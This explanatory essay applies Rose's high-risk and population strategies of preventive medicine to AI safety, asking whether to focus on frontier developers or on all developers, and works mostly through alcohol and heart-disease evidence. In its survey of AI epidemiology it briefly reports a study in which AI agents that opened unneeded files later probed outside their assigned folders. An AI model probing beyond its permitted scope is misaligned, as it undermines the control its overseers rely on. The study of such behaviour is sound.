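# Should AI safety effort concentrate on frontier developers or raise practice across the whole field?

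## What are the two strategies, and how do they apply to AI developers?

Preventive medicine has two ways to prevent disease. Doctors can look for the people most likely to fall ill and treat them early, or a society can try to lower everyone's risk a little, for instance by getting food companies to use less salt. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose called these the high-risk strategy and the population strategy in *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985). Public health researchers have argued ever since about how to divide effort between them.

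AI safety, the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, involves a similar choice. A handful of companies, the frontier developers, train models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Many more organisations train weaker models or adapt models that others have trained. Governments, funders and researchers have limited money and staff. They can concentrate on frontier developers (the frontier strategy) or try to improve safety practices among all AI developers (the field-wide strategy).

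### Causes of cases and causes of incidence

Rose began with a question he liked to ask medical students: why did this patient get this disease at this time? Answering it usually means comparing sick people with the healthy people around them, and he argued that this comparison can miss the main cause of a disease. If everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, researchers who compared lung cancer patients with their neighbours would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Smoking would still be causing the cancers, but without non-smokers for comparison, the researchers would see only the effect of differences in inherited susceptibility.

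Rose compared the blood pressure of middle-aged Kenyan nomads with that of middle-aged London civil servants. Blood pressure varied among the men in each group by about the same proportion, perhaps for much the same reasons, mainly genetic ones. But the whole London distribution was higher, so high blood pressure was common in London and absent among the nomads. Studying why one civil servant differs from another would not explain that gap. Rose therefore separated the causes of cases (why this person and not that one) from the causes of incidence (why one population has a higher rate of new disease than another). Researchers need different studies to find the two kinds of cause, which may have little to do with each other.

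### Cutting off the top, or shifting the whole

The high-risk strategy acts on the causes of individual cases. It screens for people at high risk and treats them to lower that risk, leaving everyone else's risk unchanged. The population strategy acts on the causes of incidence, the rate of new cases in the population, and tries to shift the whole risk distribution downward.

Rose saw merits in the high-risk strategy. The advice fits the person who gets it, since a smoker with a cough has a special reason to stop, and that motivates both patient and doctor. In one of his trials, his team screened some 20,000 London civil servants, picked out about 1,500 smokers with further signs of heart or lung risk, and counselled a random half of them. He called the quitting results excellent and attributed them to the men knowing they had a special reason to stop. Concentrating on a few people also makes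 better use of scarce staff. And if a treatment's side effects are much the same for everybody, the balance of benefit over harm is best for the people who benefit most.

He also had several objections. Screening costs money, has to be repeated, tends to attract the people who need it least, and identifies many borderline cases for whom doctors have no suitable treatment. The strategy has to continue indefinitely, because it leaves the underlying cause in place and every generation brings new susceptible people. It asks those people to eat, drink or smoke differently from their friends. Screening is also poor at predicting who will become ill. In a British heart disease study he cited, men with both risk factors and signs of poor blood supply to the heart made up 2% of participants and had 12% of the heart attacks. Even in this group, 78% had no heart attack within five years.

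The remaining objection is arithmetic, and Rose made it with figures on Down's syndrome, a condition whose risk rises steeply with the mother's age.

| Mother's age | Share of all cases | Share of all births | Cases per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 51% | 78% | 0.7 |
| 30–34 | 20% | 16% | 1.3 |
| 35–39 | 16% | 5% | 3.7 |
| 40–44 | 11% | 0.95% | 13.1 |
| 45 and over | 2% | 0.05% | 34.6 |

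Mothers of 45 or over had about fifty times the risk of mothers under 30, but there were so many younger mothers that they had half the cases. Mothers of 40 and over had about 1% of births and 13% of cases, so a programme that reached all of them would still miss 87% of cases. Rose concluded that many people at small risk may produce more cases than a few people at high risk. Whether they do depends on how steeply risk rises and how many people are at each level of risk (the product of the two is the harm density).

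The same table can also support the high-risk strategy. Per birth, mothers aged 40 and over had about twenty times as many cases as mothers under 30, so anyone who can reach only a few people should start with them. The older group looks like a minor target by total cases but the obvious one by cases per person reached.

Rose's main argument for the population strategy was that it addresses the cause of disease. It can also achieve more than one would guess. Rose calculated from American data that lowering everyone's blood pressure by a modest 10 mm Hg would cut the deaths attributable to blood pressure by about 30%. Once a norm has changed and food companies have adapted to it, people no longer have to make a special effort.

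The drawbacks of the population strategy mirror the merits of the high-risk strategy. Each person gains very little, so few feel any urgency, and doctors lose heart when only 5 or 10% of their patients give up smoking. Worse, a small harm can cancel a small benefit. In a World Health Organization trial, the cholesterol-lowering drug clofibrate seems to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complication rate was only about one in a thousand a year. Rose was therefore fairly relaxed about removing an abnormal exposure such as tobacco smoke, but wanted proper evidence of safety before anyone gave healthy people something new, such as a drug. *Combating Disease Mongering*, a 2006 commentary, argued that the medical world had accepted his case for shifting the whole curve but overlooked these warnings.

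He also did not think that health services usually had to choose between the two strategies, and he expected many diseases to need both for a long time. But he regarded the high-risk strategy as a stopgap while the causes of incidence were unknown or could not be controlled, and he gave priority to finding and controlling those causes.

### Three ideas under one name

Rose called the first of those drawbacks the "prevention paradox": a measure can bring large benefits to a population yet offer little to each participant. Seat belts were one of his examples, since almost everyone who wears one on a given trip would have arrived safely without it. Cambridge Public Health's *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* uses the term in the same sense, for a policy that is brilliant for the population but only marginally useful to any individual.

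Many later writers instead use the name for the Down's syndrome point, that most cases arise among people at low or moderate risk. Walsh, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *How many future dementia cases would be missed by a high-risk screening program?*, reported that "Rose's prevention paradox" applied to dementia because most cases over 29 years of follow-up came from people at normal risk. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* credits Rose with coining the term in this second sense. *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* conflates the two senses, stating the point about where most cases arise and then quoting the definition of the paradox as if it restated that point.

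The prevention paradox is different from the claim about where most cases arise. Suppose everybody in a town has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of catching a disease. The claim about where most cases arise doesn't apply, because there are no high-risk and low-risk groups to compare. The prevention paradox still holds in full, because even a perfect vaccine would make no difference to 999 people in every thousand. The paradox explains why people may not bother to take part in prevention. The other claim is about how cases are distributed, and it will be false for some diseases.

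During the COVID-19 pandemic, a third use of "prevention paradox" spread. People questioned the precautions because the predicted wave of infection had not come, and commentators applied the term to that reaction. A better name is the "preparedness paradox", in which precautions that work also remove the evidence that anyone needed them. People can make this mistake when they judge a measure afterwards, whichever strategy they chose.

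A small developer may gain little from its own spending on safety, which would be a version of the prevention paradox. This is easy to confuse with the claim that small developers cause most of the harm, but it is not evidence for or against that claim.

### Public health ideas in AI so far

In *AI Governance* (2024), Wagner, Doerr and Schmit wrote that they knew of no deliberate attempt to apply a public health perspective to AI governance. They suggested borrowing several ideas from public health, including harm reduction, the principle that a workable partial remedy may be better than an ideal one that runs into practical obstacles. They therefore favoured starting with voluntary standards, which can change as fast as the technology, rather than statutes.

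Since then, researchers have borrowed mostly from epidemiology's methods of measurement. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, point out that counts of AI incidents, like counts of infections, can rise for different reasons. The systems may have become more dangerous, more people may be using them, or journalists may have started paying attention. They propose that experts sort each type of incident into one of six phases, from no evidenced occurrence, through rapid expansion, to rare and mitigated. For self-driving cars, they could check media reports against the collision reports that California requires and divide by miles driven. Most AI harms have no comparable measure of use. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) similarly estimates trends in harm and trends in use separately. Likewise, if nobody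 knows how much people use each company's models, a count of incidents cannot show which company is riskier.

Other work differs mainly in what it treats as the patient. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) treats people as the patients and AI as an exposure, somewhat like air pollution. AI reaches even people who never open a chatbot, because algorithms rank their news and process their insurance claims. In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, Jiang and Colditz (2026) treat AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own with software tools, as the patients and the underlying model as their genes. They followed 200 agents through 18 tasks each. Once an agent had opened files it did not need, its odds of later probing outside its assigned folder were about twice as high. In *Toward AI epidemiology*, Tempest-Walters (2026) studies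 individual exchanges between a professional and an AI system, and hopes to detect risk from patterns across many of them, much as researchers linked smoking to lung cancer before anyone understood the molecular mechanism. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) models unsafe behaviour as an infectious disease that spreads from one agent to another.

Dockweiler, Westfeld and Schulenkorf (2026) do use Rose's own distinction in *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention*, a paper on chatbots that tailor health messages to each user. They worry that these tools, which can only address individuals, will draw effort away from the price, availability and marketing of alcohol and tobacco. The population here is still people at risk of illness, and AI is a tool for reaching them.

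Nobody appears to have applied Rose's comparison to AI developers. *Don't just aim for frontier labs*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, comes closest. It argues that safety specialists belong in every organisation that uses AI as well as in the companies that build the models. It draws on precedents from aviation, banking and other regulated industries, but not on epidemiology.

### Developers in the place of patients

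OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier developers. Follower developers are those whose best models trail the frontier by months or more. Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies or monitor what people do with them. A company can be both a follower and an open-weight developer, because "follower" describes how good its models are and "open-weight" describes how it releases them.

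Some firms adapt another company's large model instead of training their own. A bank, for example, might build a loan-scoring tool on a model it rents. The European Union's AI Act separates the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. But *Don't just aim for frontier labs* points out that a deployer takes on a provider's heavier duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's use to a high-risk one.

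Much of the thinking about AI governance has left out most of these organisations. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) described an approach built around closed frontier models and the large, trackable computing clusters used to train them, and argued that the technology was already moving away from both.

The analogy below puts AI developers in the place of patients. Whether its conditions hold is a separate question.

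| Preventive medicine | AI development |
|---|---|
| A person | A developer |
| Exposure, such as high blood pressure | Weak safety practice, which matters more the more capable the models are |
| Disease | Serious harm from the developer's models |
| Screening | A coverage threshold: a cut-off, such as revenue or the computation spent on training, that decides which developers a rule covers |
| High-risk strategy | Frontier strategy |
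| Population strategy | Field-wide strategy |

The comparison in the second row is somewhat weak. A man with very high blood pressure is at the top of the one scale that matters, whereas frontier developers are at the top for capability but may well be more careful than the companies behind them. Calling them the high-risk group assumes that their capability raises risk more than any extra care lowers it, and that assumption needs evidence.

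*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 specialists, who assigned primary responsibility for most risks to developers of general-purpose AI, together with governments, regulators and standards bodies. This only partly settles where safety effort should go, because responsibility for preventing a harm differs from the probability of causing it, and many general-purpose developers are followers rather than frontier developers.

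The survey also found that the people most vulnerable to the risks are not the ones responsible for them, so the analogy with Rose's patients is imperfect. A developer that improves its safety practice mostly protects other people, so it probably has less motive to take part than a patient who protects himself, if only slightly, by lowering his blood pressure.

The analogy has three further weak points. First, there are few developers, and a rule that holds across thousands of births may not hold across a dozen companies. Second, developers influence one another by copying methods and racing to release, while one civil servant's blood pressure has little effect on his colleague's (although Rose did note that people find it hard to behave differently from their peers). Third, a heart attack counts as one case whoever has it, whereas a single AI failure might do more harm than all the others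 combined.

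## When does lowering everyone's risk prevent more harm than treating those at highest risk?

Rose used figures on mothers' ages to answer this question for one condition. Generalizing his calculation shows when his conclusion holds and when it reverses. Alcohol is a good test case because researchers in several countries have estimated who drinks how much and who comes to harm.

### Adding up the harm

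Write p(x) for the share of people at exposure level x, and r(x) for their risk. The function r is the risk function. Their product is the harm density, and adding it up over every level gives the total harm per head:

total harm = Σ p(x) × r(x)

Suppose 9,000 people have one drink a day and 1,000 people have five. If each daily drink adds a one-in-a-thousand risk of a disease, the light drinkers have 9 cases and the heavy drinkers have 5. Each heavy drinker runs five times the risk, yet almost two-thirds of the cases are among the light drinkers. If risk instead rises with the square of the number of drinks, five drinks are 25 times as dangerous as one. The light drinkers still have 9 cases, but the heavy drinkers have 25, about three-quarters of the total.

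The shape of the risk function also determines whose drinking is most worth reducing. If the function is linear, cutting one drink a day prevents the same harm whoever does it, so only total consumption matters. Under the squared function, a heavy drinker who goes from five drinks a day to four lowers their risk by nine in a thousand, while a light drinker who gives up their only daily drink lowers it by one in a thousand.

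The alcohol researcher Ole-Jørgen Skog set out this argument in 1999. As Rossow, Bogstrand and colleagues (2013) summarise it in *Associations between heavy episodic drinking and alcohol related injuries*, when risk rises with drinking in a more or less straight line, most harm comes from the low-risk majority because they account for most heavy drinking sessions. Sherk, Churchill and colleagues (2024) likewise argue, in *Distributions of alcohol use and alcohol-caused death and disability in Canada*, that risk has to rise very steeply before most of the harm falls on the heaviest drinkers.

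If risk rises in a straight line from zero, a group's share of the harm equals its share of the alcohol consumed. Most of the harm therefore falls outside the heaviest drinkers only if they drink less than half of the alcohol. In Canada the top 10% of drinkers consume just under half. In the United States they consume 55–61%, according to figures that Sherk and colleagues cite, so under the same assumption most of the American harm would be in the top 10%.

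### Shifting everyone against treating the top

Suppose that exposure follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and let x be exposure measured in standard deviations from the average. Let risk be proportional to exp(bx), so that each extra standard deviation of exposure multiplies risk by exp(b).

If exposure follows a bell curve and risk rises in proportion to exp(bx), where x is exposure in standard deviations, then harm is distributed across exposure levels in a bell curve of the same width, centred b standard deviations higher. At b = 2, harm peaks at an exposure that only about 2% of people exceed.

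The top 10% of people are at least 1.28 standard deviations above the average. Their share of the harm is the part of the harm density beyond that point, Φ(b − 1.28), where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z. This share exceeds half when b is greater than 1.28, meaning that each standard deviation multiplies risk by at least 3.6.

A treatment that removed all risk from everyone in the top 10% would prevent their share of the harm. The population strategy instead lowers everyone's exposure by d standard deviations. Each person's risk falls from exp(bx) to exp(b(x − d)), the same proportional cut for everybody, so the strategy prevents 1 − exp(−bd) of the harm. The table uses d = 0.5, a large shift that gives the average person the exposure that someone at the 31st percentile had before.

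| Steepness b | Risk multiplies per standard deviation by | Remove all risk in the top 10% | Bring the top 10% down to average exposure | Remove all risk in half of the top 10% | Shift everyone down by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 22% | 13% | 11% | 22% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 39% | 33% | 19% | 39% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 76% | 75% | 38% | 63% |

At b = 0.5 and b = 1, the shift prevents as much harm as a perfect treatment of the top group. At b = 2, the treatment prevents more, 76% compared with 63%. But this comparison favors the treatment by assuming that it removes all of the top group's risk, including risk unrelated to the exposure. Even if b were zero and exposure made no difference, the perfect treatment would still prevent 10% of the harm. A fairer comparison assumes that treatment lowers the top group to average exposure. The shift then prevents clearly more harm at b = 0.5 and slightly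 more at b = 1, while the result at b = 2 hardly changes.

The share of the top group that the treatment reaches matters even more. If it reaches only half of the group, it prevents half as much harm, and the shift prevents more in all three rows. For any b of 0.5 or higher, a perfect treatment has to reach at least about 80% of the top 10% to match this shift.

That result depends on the size of the shift. If a population strategy lowers exposure by only a tenth of a standard deviation, it prevents 5%, 10% and 18% of the harm in the three rows. Treating half of the top group then prevents about twice as much in each row. So a steep risk function is neither necessary nor sufficient for targeting to prevent more harm. A planner also has to know how many of the high-risk people a programme can reach, and how far it can realistically lower everyone else's exposure.

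The example shows that a population strategy can prevent more harm even when the low-risk majority doesn't have most of it. At b = 2, the top 10% have 76% of the harm, but the shift still prevents more than a treatment that reaches only half of them. The shift cuts every risk by the same proportion, so 76% of the harm it prevents would also have fallen on the top 10%, making them the main beneficiaries of a measure aimed at everyone.

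For a focus on frontier developers to prevent more harm than raising practice across the field, those developers would have to account for a large share of the harm, and the effort would have to reach nearly all of them. Nearly all of a dozen companies may be easier to reach than nearly all of a million patients, but that doesn't show whether those companies account for most of the harm.

### What the alcohol studies found

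Kreitman (1986), in *Alcohol Consumption and the Preventive Paradox*, reported that people who drank more than the "safe limits" were at high risk but made up only a minority of alcohol casualties. This is what alcohol researchers usually mean by the prevention paradox. Much of the later evidence came from surveys in which people reported their own drinking and problems, and critics doubted that the paradox would hold for serious harm.

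Poikolainen, Paljarvi and Mäkelä (2007), in *Alcohol and the preventive paradox*, checked this with Finnish hospital and death registers. They pooled the 1969, 1976 and 1984 surveys of people aged 15 to 69 and followed the respondents in the registers until the end of 2002. For self-reported problems, they used the 1984 survey and another from 1992. For each sex, they compared the 10% who drank most with the other 90% of drinkers.

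Among men, the lower 90% had 70% of self-reported problems, 70% of alcohol-related hospital admissions and 64% of alcohol-related deaths, so the register results were similar to the questionnaire results. Among women, the lower 90% had 64% of problems, 60% of admissions and 93% of deaths. Taken literally, the last figure means that the heaviest-drinking women were less likely than other women drinkers to die from alcohol. A small number of deaths might explain this surprising result, or women might have changed how much they drank in the decades after the survey. Either way, the figure is weak evidence about the risk function.

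In a case-control study, Rossow and colleagues compared 534 injured patients at an Oslo emergency department with 1,947 people from a national survey of the general population. The patients had alcohol in their blood or said they had been drinking in the six hours before their injury. Both groups reported how often they had been clearly drunk in the past year.

Drinkers who got drunk several times a month or more were 6.6% of the drinkers in the survey and 41.6% of the injured patients. The heaviest group, who got drunk several times a week, had about 34 times the odds of injury of drinkers who never got drunk, after adjustment for age and sex. They accounted for only 26% of the injuries because they were 2.8% of drinkers. Rossow and colleagues found that a straight line closely fitted the rise in risk. Only 53% of the people they approached for the survey took part, and heavy drinkers may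 have been less likely to do so. If so, the high-risk group is larger than 6.6% of drinkers, and injuries are less concentrated than they appear.

O'Dwyer, Mongan and colleagues (2019), in *Drinking patterns and the distribution of alcohol-related harms in Ireland*, instead defined high-risk drinkers as those who met the criteria for alcohol dependence. In a 2013 survey of 4,338 drinkers, 6.9% did. The survey asked about eight harms from the person's own drinking, including fights, accidents, and damage to finances, health, work and marriage. Dependent drinkers accounted for 27.4% of the harms reported.

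This figure is probably too low. The survey captured only 39% of the alcohol sold in Ireland that year, and such surveys often miss the heaviest drinkers. The scoring also gave one point for a harm that happened once and two points for one that happened more than once, so someone who had ten accidents scored the same as someone who had two. Repeated harms were much more common among dependent drinkers, 46% of whom reported damage to their finances more than once, compared with 2% of low-risk drinkers.

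To work out the harm density, Sherk and colleagues used sales and survey data to estimate how much Canadians drink, took the risk functions for individual diseases and injuries from earlier research, and calculated lifetime deaths at each level of drinking. The top 10% of drinkers accounted for 44.7% of alcohol-caused deaths among men and 46.9% among women. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 46.9% as the share of the other 90% of women.) Harm density was highest at 25 grams of pure alcohol a day for men (less than two Canadian standard drinks) and 13 grams for women (less than one).

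The men's peak is somewhat uncertain because it falls exactly where the risk function for one kind of stroke jumps, a jump that Sherk and colleagues attribute to how earlier studies grouped drinkers. The curve is also fairly flat around the peak. Men drinking 10 to 20 grams a day accounted for 11% of the deaths, those drinking 20 to 30 grams for 12.5%, and those drinking 30 to 40 grams for 12%.

Each group's share of the deaths was close to its share of the alcohol. The top 5% of men drank 30% of men's alcohol and had 29% of the deaths, while the bottom half drank 9% and had 9% of the deaths. We would expect this pattern if risk rose in a straight line with consumption, but Sherk and colleagues calculated the deaths from risk functions instead of counting them, so the pattern is not an independent test. They also assumed that each person drinks the same amount throughout life and left out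 harm to other people.

### Where high risk begins

In all of these studies, except for deaths among Finnish women, the heaviest drinkers had a disproportionate share of the harm but less than half of the total. How much this means depends on the cutoff the researchers used to define the heaviest drinkers. The table compares different cutoffs within three of the studies.

| Study | Who counts as high risk | Share of drinkers | Share of harm |
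|---|---|---|---|
| Rossow and colleagues, injuries | Drunk several times a week | 2.8% | 26% |
| | Drunk several times a month or more | 6.6% | 42% |
| | Drunk once a month or more | 11.9% | 55% |
| O’Dwyer and colleagues, self-reported harms | Dependent on alcohol | 6.9% | 27% |
| | Dependent, or a heavy session at least monthly | 38% | 62% |
| | Dependent, or any heavy session in the past year | 69% | 86% |
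| Sherk and colleagues, deaths among men | Top 5% by volume | 5% | 29% |
| | Top 10% by volume | 10% | 45% |
| | Top 20% by volume | 20% | 64% |

The Norwegian result reverses if the high-risk group includes people who get drunk once a month, even though the group is then still only an eighth of drinkers. Rossow and colleagues chose their cut-off to capture between 5% and 10% of drinkers, which is reasonable, but nothing in the data makes it the right one. In Ireland, the high-risk group has most of the harm only once it includes more than a third of drinkers, and a programme for that many drinkers is hardly a high-risk strategy.

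Sherk and colleagues also cite an earlier Canadian study in which the 12% of people who drank above the national guidelines accounted for 62% of alcohol-caused deaths. Widening the group from 10% to 12% of people could not by itself raise its share of deaths from 45% to 62%. The earlier study used a different model, so the answer evidently depends on modelling choices as well as on the cut-off.

Alcohol companies have an interest in which drinkers count as high-risk. Kuntsche (2026), in *The uncomfortable truth about alcohol*, quotes an Australian industry body that wants governments to target people who misuse alcohol and leave moderate drinkers alone. He replies that low-to-moderate drinkers cause most of the harm because there are so many of them. Sherk and colleagues likewise call it false that harm occurs mainly within a small group of heavy drinkers. Their own figures are closer to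 an even split between heavy drinkers and everyone else, which does not support the industry's position. But a man in the heaviest-drinking 10% was still about seven times as likely to die from alcohol as the average man in the other 90%.

### Which exposure and which harm

All of this assumes that researchers have measured the exposure that matters. Someone who has one drink every evening and someone who has seven on a Saturday have the same weekly average, but the Saturday drinker is much more likely to get into a fight. *Re: Gmel et al (2000)*, a commentary on a Swiss study, points out that moderate drinkers report most of the social problems when researchers classify people by average volume. The pattern "vanishes" when researchers classify people by whether they ever drink 50 grams or more of alcohol on one occasion. People who do so, at least occasionally, report most of the problems.

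In the worked example, a poor measure of exposure makes the risk function look flatter than it is. If the measure has a correlation of ρ with true exposure, the people it places in the top 10% account for a share Φ(ρb − 1.28) of the harm. At b = 2 and a correlation of 0.5, that share is 39%, compared with 76% for the true top 10%. A study may therefore find harm widely spread because the risk function is flat or because the measure is bad. Either problem limits a targeted programme to the same extent, unless a better measure is available. A population strategy doesn't have to pick anyone out, so a bad measure doesn't affect it, but a flat risk function reduces the harm it can prevent.

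Even with a better measure, targeting is not always the best approach. According to the same commentary, occasional heavy sessions are common enough to justify interventions for the general population. The Irish figures support this, since 69% of drinkers were either dependent or had at least one heavy session in the year.

The high-risk group's share also depends on the type of harm. In Norway the group had 48% of alcohol-related violent injuries but 36% of accidents. Among Canadian men, the top 10% had 45% of deaths and just over half of the healthy years of life lost to death and disability. O'Dwyer and colleagues cite an American study in which dependent drinkers, about 10% of the sample, accounted for 57% of drink-driving incidents. Simple counts also ignore severity. The commentary on the Swiss study leaves open whether people who drink heavily both on average and in single sessions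 have the worst and most expensive problems. If they do, their share of the total damage is larger than their share of the incidents.

One reason for these differences is that risk rises with exposure in different ways for different harms. *Scientific Findings of the Alcohol Intake & Health Study* (Shield, Keyes and colleagues, 2025), a draft report for the US government, estimated this relationship for several harms from alcohol. For men aged 15 to 20, most alcohol-caused deaths come from crashes, violence and other injuries, and three drinks a day carry about three and a half times the risk of one, which is close to a straight-line increase. For liver cirrhosis in men, three drinks a day carry about seven times the added risk of one. The case for concentrating on heavy drinkers is therefore stronger for cirrhosis than for injuries among the young.

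The risk curve for all causes of death combined has yet another shape. According to the published version of the study, quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Moderate Alcohol Consumption Associated With Increased Risk Of Mortality And Morbidity*, the lifetime risk of an alcohol-caused death is 1 in 1,000 for people who have just over 7 drinks a week and 1 in 100 above 8.5. For men it reaches about 1 in 25 at 14 drinks. If risk is negligible up to 7 drinks a week and then climbs this fast, cutting down would prevent few deaths among the lightest drinkers. But the point where risk starts to climb steeply is very uncertain. In the draft, the plausible range for where men reach a risk of 1 in 100 ran from 1 to 14 drinks a week.

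### Does everyone's drinking fall together?

The worked example lowers everyone's exposure by the same amount. *The use of epidemiology in alcohol research* (Rossow and Norström, 2012) gives some support for this by describing how light and heavy drinkers tend to change their consumption in the same direction when a country's total consumption changes. Rossow and Norström also expect a population strategy to do more than a high-risk strategy against violence and accidents, because the lower-risk majority of drinkers accounts for most of the incidents. Boston University's *Unhealthy Alcohol Use and the Preventive Paradox*, a summary of the Finnish study, similarly concludes that prevention must reach the majority of drinkers.

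Which strategy prevents more harm depends on how much each can change, as well as on how harm is distributed. In Canada, where the risk of alcohol-caused death rises nearly linearly with consumption, a 10% cut in everyone's drinking would prevent roughly 10% of those deaths. Among men, a perfect treatment would prevent the same number if it reached about 22% of the top tenth of drinkers. To match a 25% cut, it would have to reach 56% of them. Rossow and Norström report that drinking fell by about that much, and mortality dropped markedly, during the Soviet anti-alcohol campaign of 1985 to 1987, but few governments would attempt anything so drastic.

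Real changes in consumption are also less even than the model assumes. Drinking rose substantially in Norway and Iceland from the early 1990s without a matching rise in measures of harm. Finland cut its alcohol taxes in 2004, and total consumption rose by about 10%. Alcohol-related deaths rose too, but mostly in less privileged groups and very little among people with jobs. Poorer Finns may have increased their drinking more when prices fell, or the same increase may have harmed them more. Sherk and colleagues note that poorer people suffer more alcohol-related harm than richer people who drink the same amount. In that case, a single risk function for the whole population is too simple, and most of the deaths prevented by a tax that treats every drinker alike could still be among the poor.

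## What happened when medicine compared the two strategies?

Most later debate about Rose's two strategies has focused on heart disease. Doctors can measure its main risk factors and lower them with drugs, and governments can influence what people eat and smoke. Researchers have therefore been able to compare the strategies in models and occasionally in trials.

Rose estimated that lowering everyone's blood pressure by 10 mm Hg would prevent about 30% of the deaths attributable to blood pressure. He based this on the Framingham study, which followed Americans with different blood pressures but did not lower anyone's. Drug trials now allow a rough check. Scimex's *Many more people could benefit from blood pressure-lowering drugs* summarises pooled results in which each 5 mm Hg fall in systolic pressure (the higher number in a reading) reduced heart attacks, strokes and other major cardiovascular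 events by about 10%, and cardiovascular deaths by 5%. A 10 mm Hg fall would therefore prevent roughly 19% of these events and 10% of these deaths. The trial figures cover all major cardiovascular events and cardiovascular deaths, while Rose counted only deaths due to blood pressure, so the estimates may be closer than they look. The trials also lasted only about four years on average. The proportional benefit was much the same at every starting pressure, as assumed in the worked example of a population-wide shift.

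A fall of that size can happen, but slowly. *The projected impact of population and high-risk strategies for risk-factor control* (Vartiainen, Laatikainen and colleagues, 2011) reports that Finland's average systolic blood pressure fell by about 7%, or roughly 10 mm Hg, over the decades after the early 1970s.

### Better prediction and the argument over 2%

When Rose wrote, doctors typically prescribed cholesterol-lowering drugs (the modern ones are statins) to anyone whose cholesterol exceeded a fixed level. Later, they began to estimate each person's overall risk from age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol. In *Revisiting Rose* (2006), Manuel, Lim and colleagues asked whether Rose's conclusion still held after this change. They used a health survey of Canadian adults to estimate how many deaths from heart disease each of three strategies would prevent over ten years.

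| Strategy | Share of adults treated | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Lower everyone's cholesterol by 2% | None individually | 5,160 |
| Statins for people with cholesterol above 6.2 mmol/L | 11.1% | 15,500 |
| Statins for people at high overall risk | 12.9% | 35,800 |

The two drug strategies treat almost the same number of people, so most of the difference in their results comes from choosing better whom to treat. Two-thirds of the people at high overall risk had cholesterol below the old cut-off. More than half of Canadian adults had less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from heart disease within ten years. Together they accounted for only 0.5% of the expected deaths, so no measure aimed at them could prevent many deaths in that time. The ten-year limit probably favors the drug strategies, though, because a young adult whose cholesterol falls now would benefit mostly later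 in life.

Most of the gap between 5,160 and 35,800 comes from assuming that every patient takes the statins as prescribed and that the population's cholesterol falls by only 2%. Manuel and colleagues took the 2% from MONICA, a study that recorded the average change over ten years in 21 countries. They acknowledged that if only 16% of the high-risk patients took their statins, the drug strategy would prevent no more deaths than the 2% fall.

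In *Will Cardiovascular Disease Prevention Widen Health Inequalities?*, Capewell and Graham (2010) set out the critics' reply that cholesterol had fallen by 10–18% in some populations and that long-term adherence to preventive drugs barely reaches 50%. These corrections change which strategy prevents more deaths. If deaths prevented rise in proportion to the fall in cholesterol, a population strategy would prevent about 26,000 deaths with a 10% fall and about 46,000 with an 18% fall. Statins at 50% adherence would prevent about 18,000, which the population strategy could match with a 7% fall.

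A government may not be able to count on a 7% fall. Vartiainen and colleagues report that cholesterol fell by more than 20% in Finland, by 4% in the United Kingdom between 1980 and 2000, and hardly at all in Australia. The 2% figure is an average of results with and without a determined policy, and the 18% figure reflects some of the best results, so neither is a safe forecast for a country that hasn't yet chosen its policy.

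The critics also objected that Manuel and colleagues had included people who already had heart disease. These patients accounted for 35% of the predicted deaths, and doctors can find them without a screening programme. Manuel and colleagues had themselves criticised *Evaluating the impact of population and high-risk strategies for the primary prevention* (Emberson, Whincup and colleagues, 2004) for leaving such patients out. Including them makes sense if the aim is to reduce deaths by any means, but Rose's question was how to stop healthy people from falling ill, so it makes sense to exclude them when answering it.

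Emberson and colleagues estimated that, among middle-aged British men, giving four kinds of drug to the 6% at highest risk would have prevented at most 11% of major cardiovascular disease. Treating the top 26% would have prevented 34%, and lowering everyone's cholesterol and blood pressure by 10% would have prevented 45%. The last figure depends partly on a correction for measurement error. A single reading is an imprecise measure of someone's usual blood pressure, so studies that rely on one understate how strongly blood pressure affects risk. Correcting for this raises the estimated benefit of a lasting fall in the population's average. Manuel and colleagues thought a 10% fall in cholesterol was optimistic.

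In *Revisiting Rose*, Manuel and colleagues declined to say which strategy would prevent more deaths. They recommended drugs for people at high risk together with population measures for groups at moderate risk. Capewell and Graham describe the paper as advocating the high-risk strategy, which overstates its position.

### Side effects and the clofibrate trial

Zulman, Vijan and colleagues (2008) added the harm that treatment can do. They simulated more than 100 million Americans aged 30 or over with no history of cardiovascular disease, and counted the events each strategy would prevent in five years. A mild measure for everyone, representing a public health campaign with no side effects, prevented 0.75 million. Treating the quarter of people with the highest LDL ("bad") cholesterol prevented 0.79 million. Treating the quarter at highest overall risk instead prevented 1.56 million, about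 twice as many. A moderately intense treatment for everyone prevented the most, 1.87 million.

The number of people who must be treated to prevent one event, called the number needed to treat, was 19 for the risk-targeted strategy and 62 for the moderate treatment of everyone. Multiplying these figures by the events each strategy prevents gives about 30 million people treated under the first and 116 million under the second. Treating the extra 86 million people prevents another 310,000 events, or one for every 280 people.

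Side effects matter so much because of that last ratio. Suppose that, over the five years, the treatment harms one person in 100 as badly as a heart attack would. The targeted strategy then causes about 0.3 million harms, and its benefits still exceed its harms by 1.26 million. Treating everyone causes 1.16 million harms, and the benefits exceed them by only 0.71 million. The two strategies have equal net benefit when the treatment harms about one person in 280. Zulman and colleagues likewise found that a small degree of harm greatly increased the advantage of targeting by risk, and that a less accurate prediction tool made targeting only modestly less efficient.

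Capewell and Graham doubted the totals. They pointed out that the simulation's mortality estimates were three times those in earlier publications, probably because it assumed that treatments work well and that patients keep taking them. Lower adherence would reduce the benefit of targeting, but it would not justify mass treatment with a drug that has side effects, since people at low risk would still have little to gain from it.

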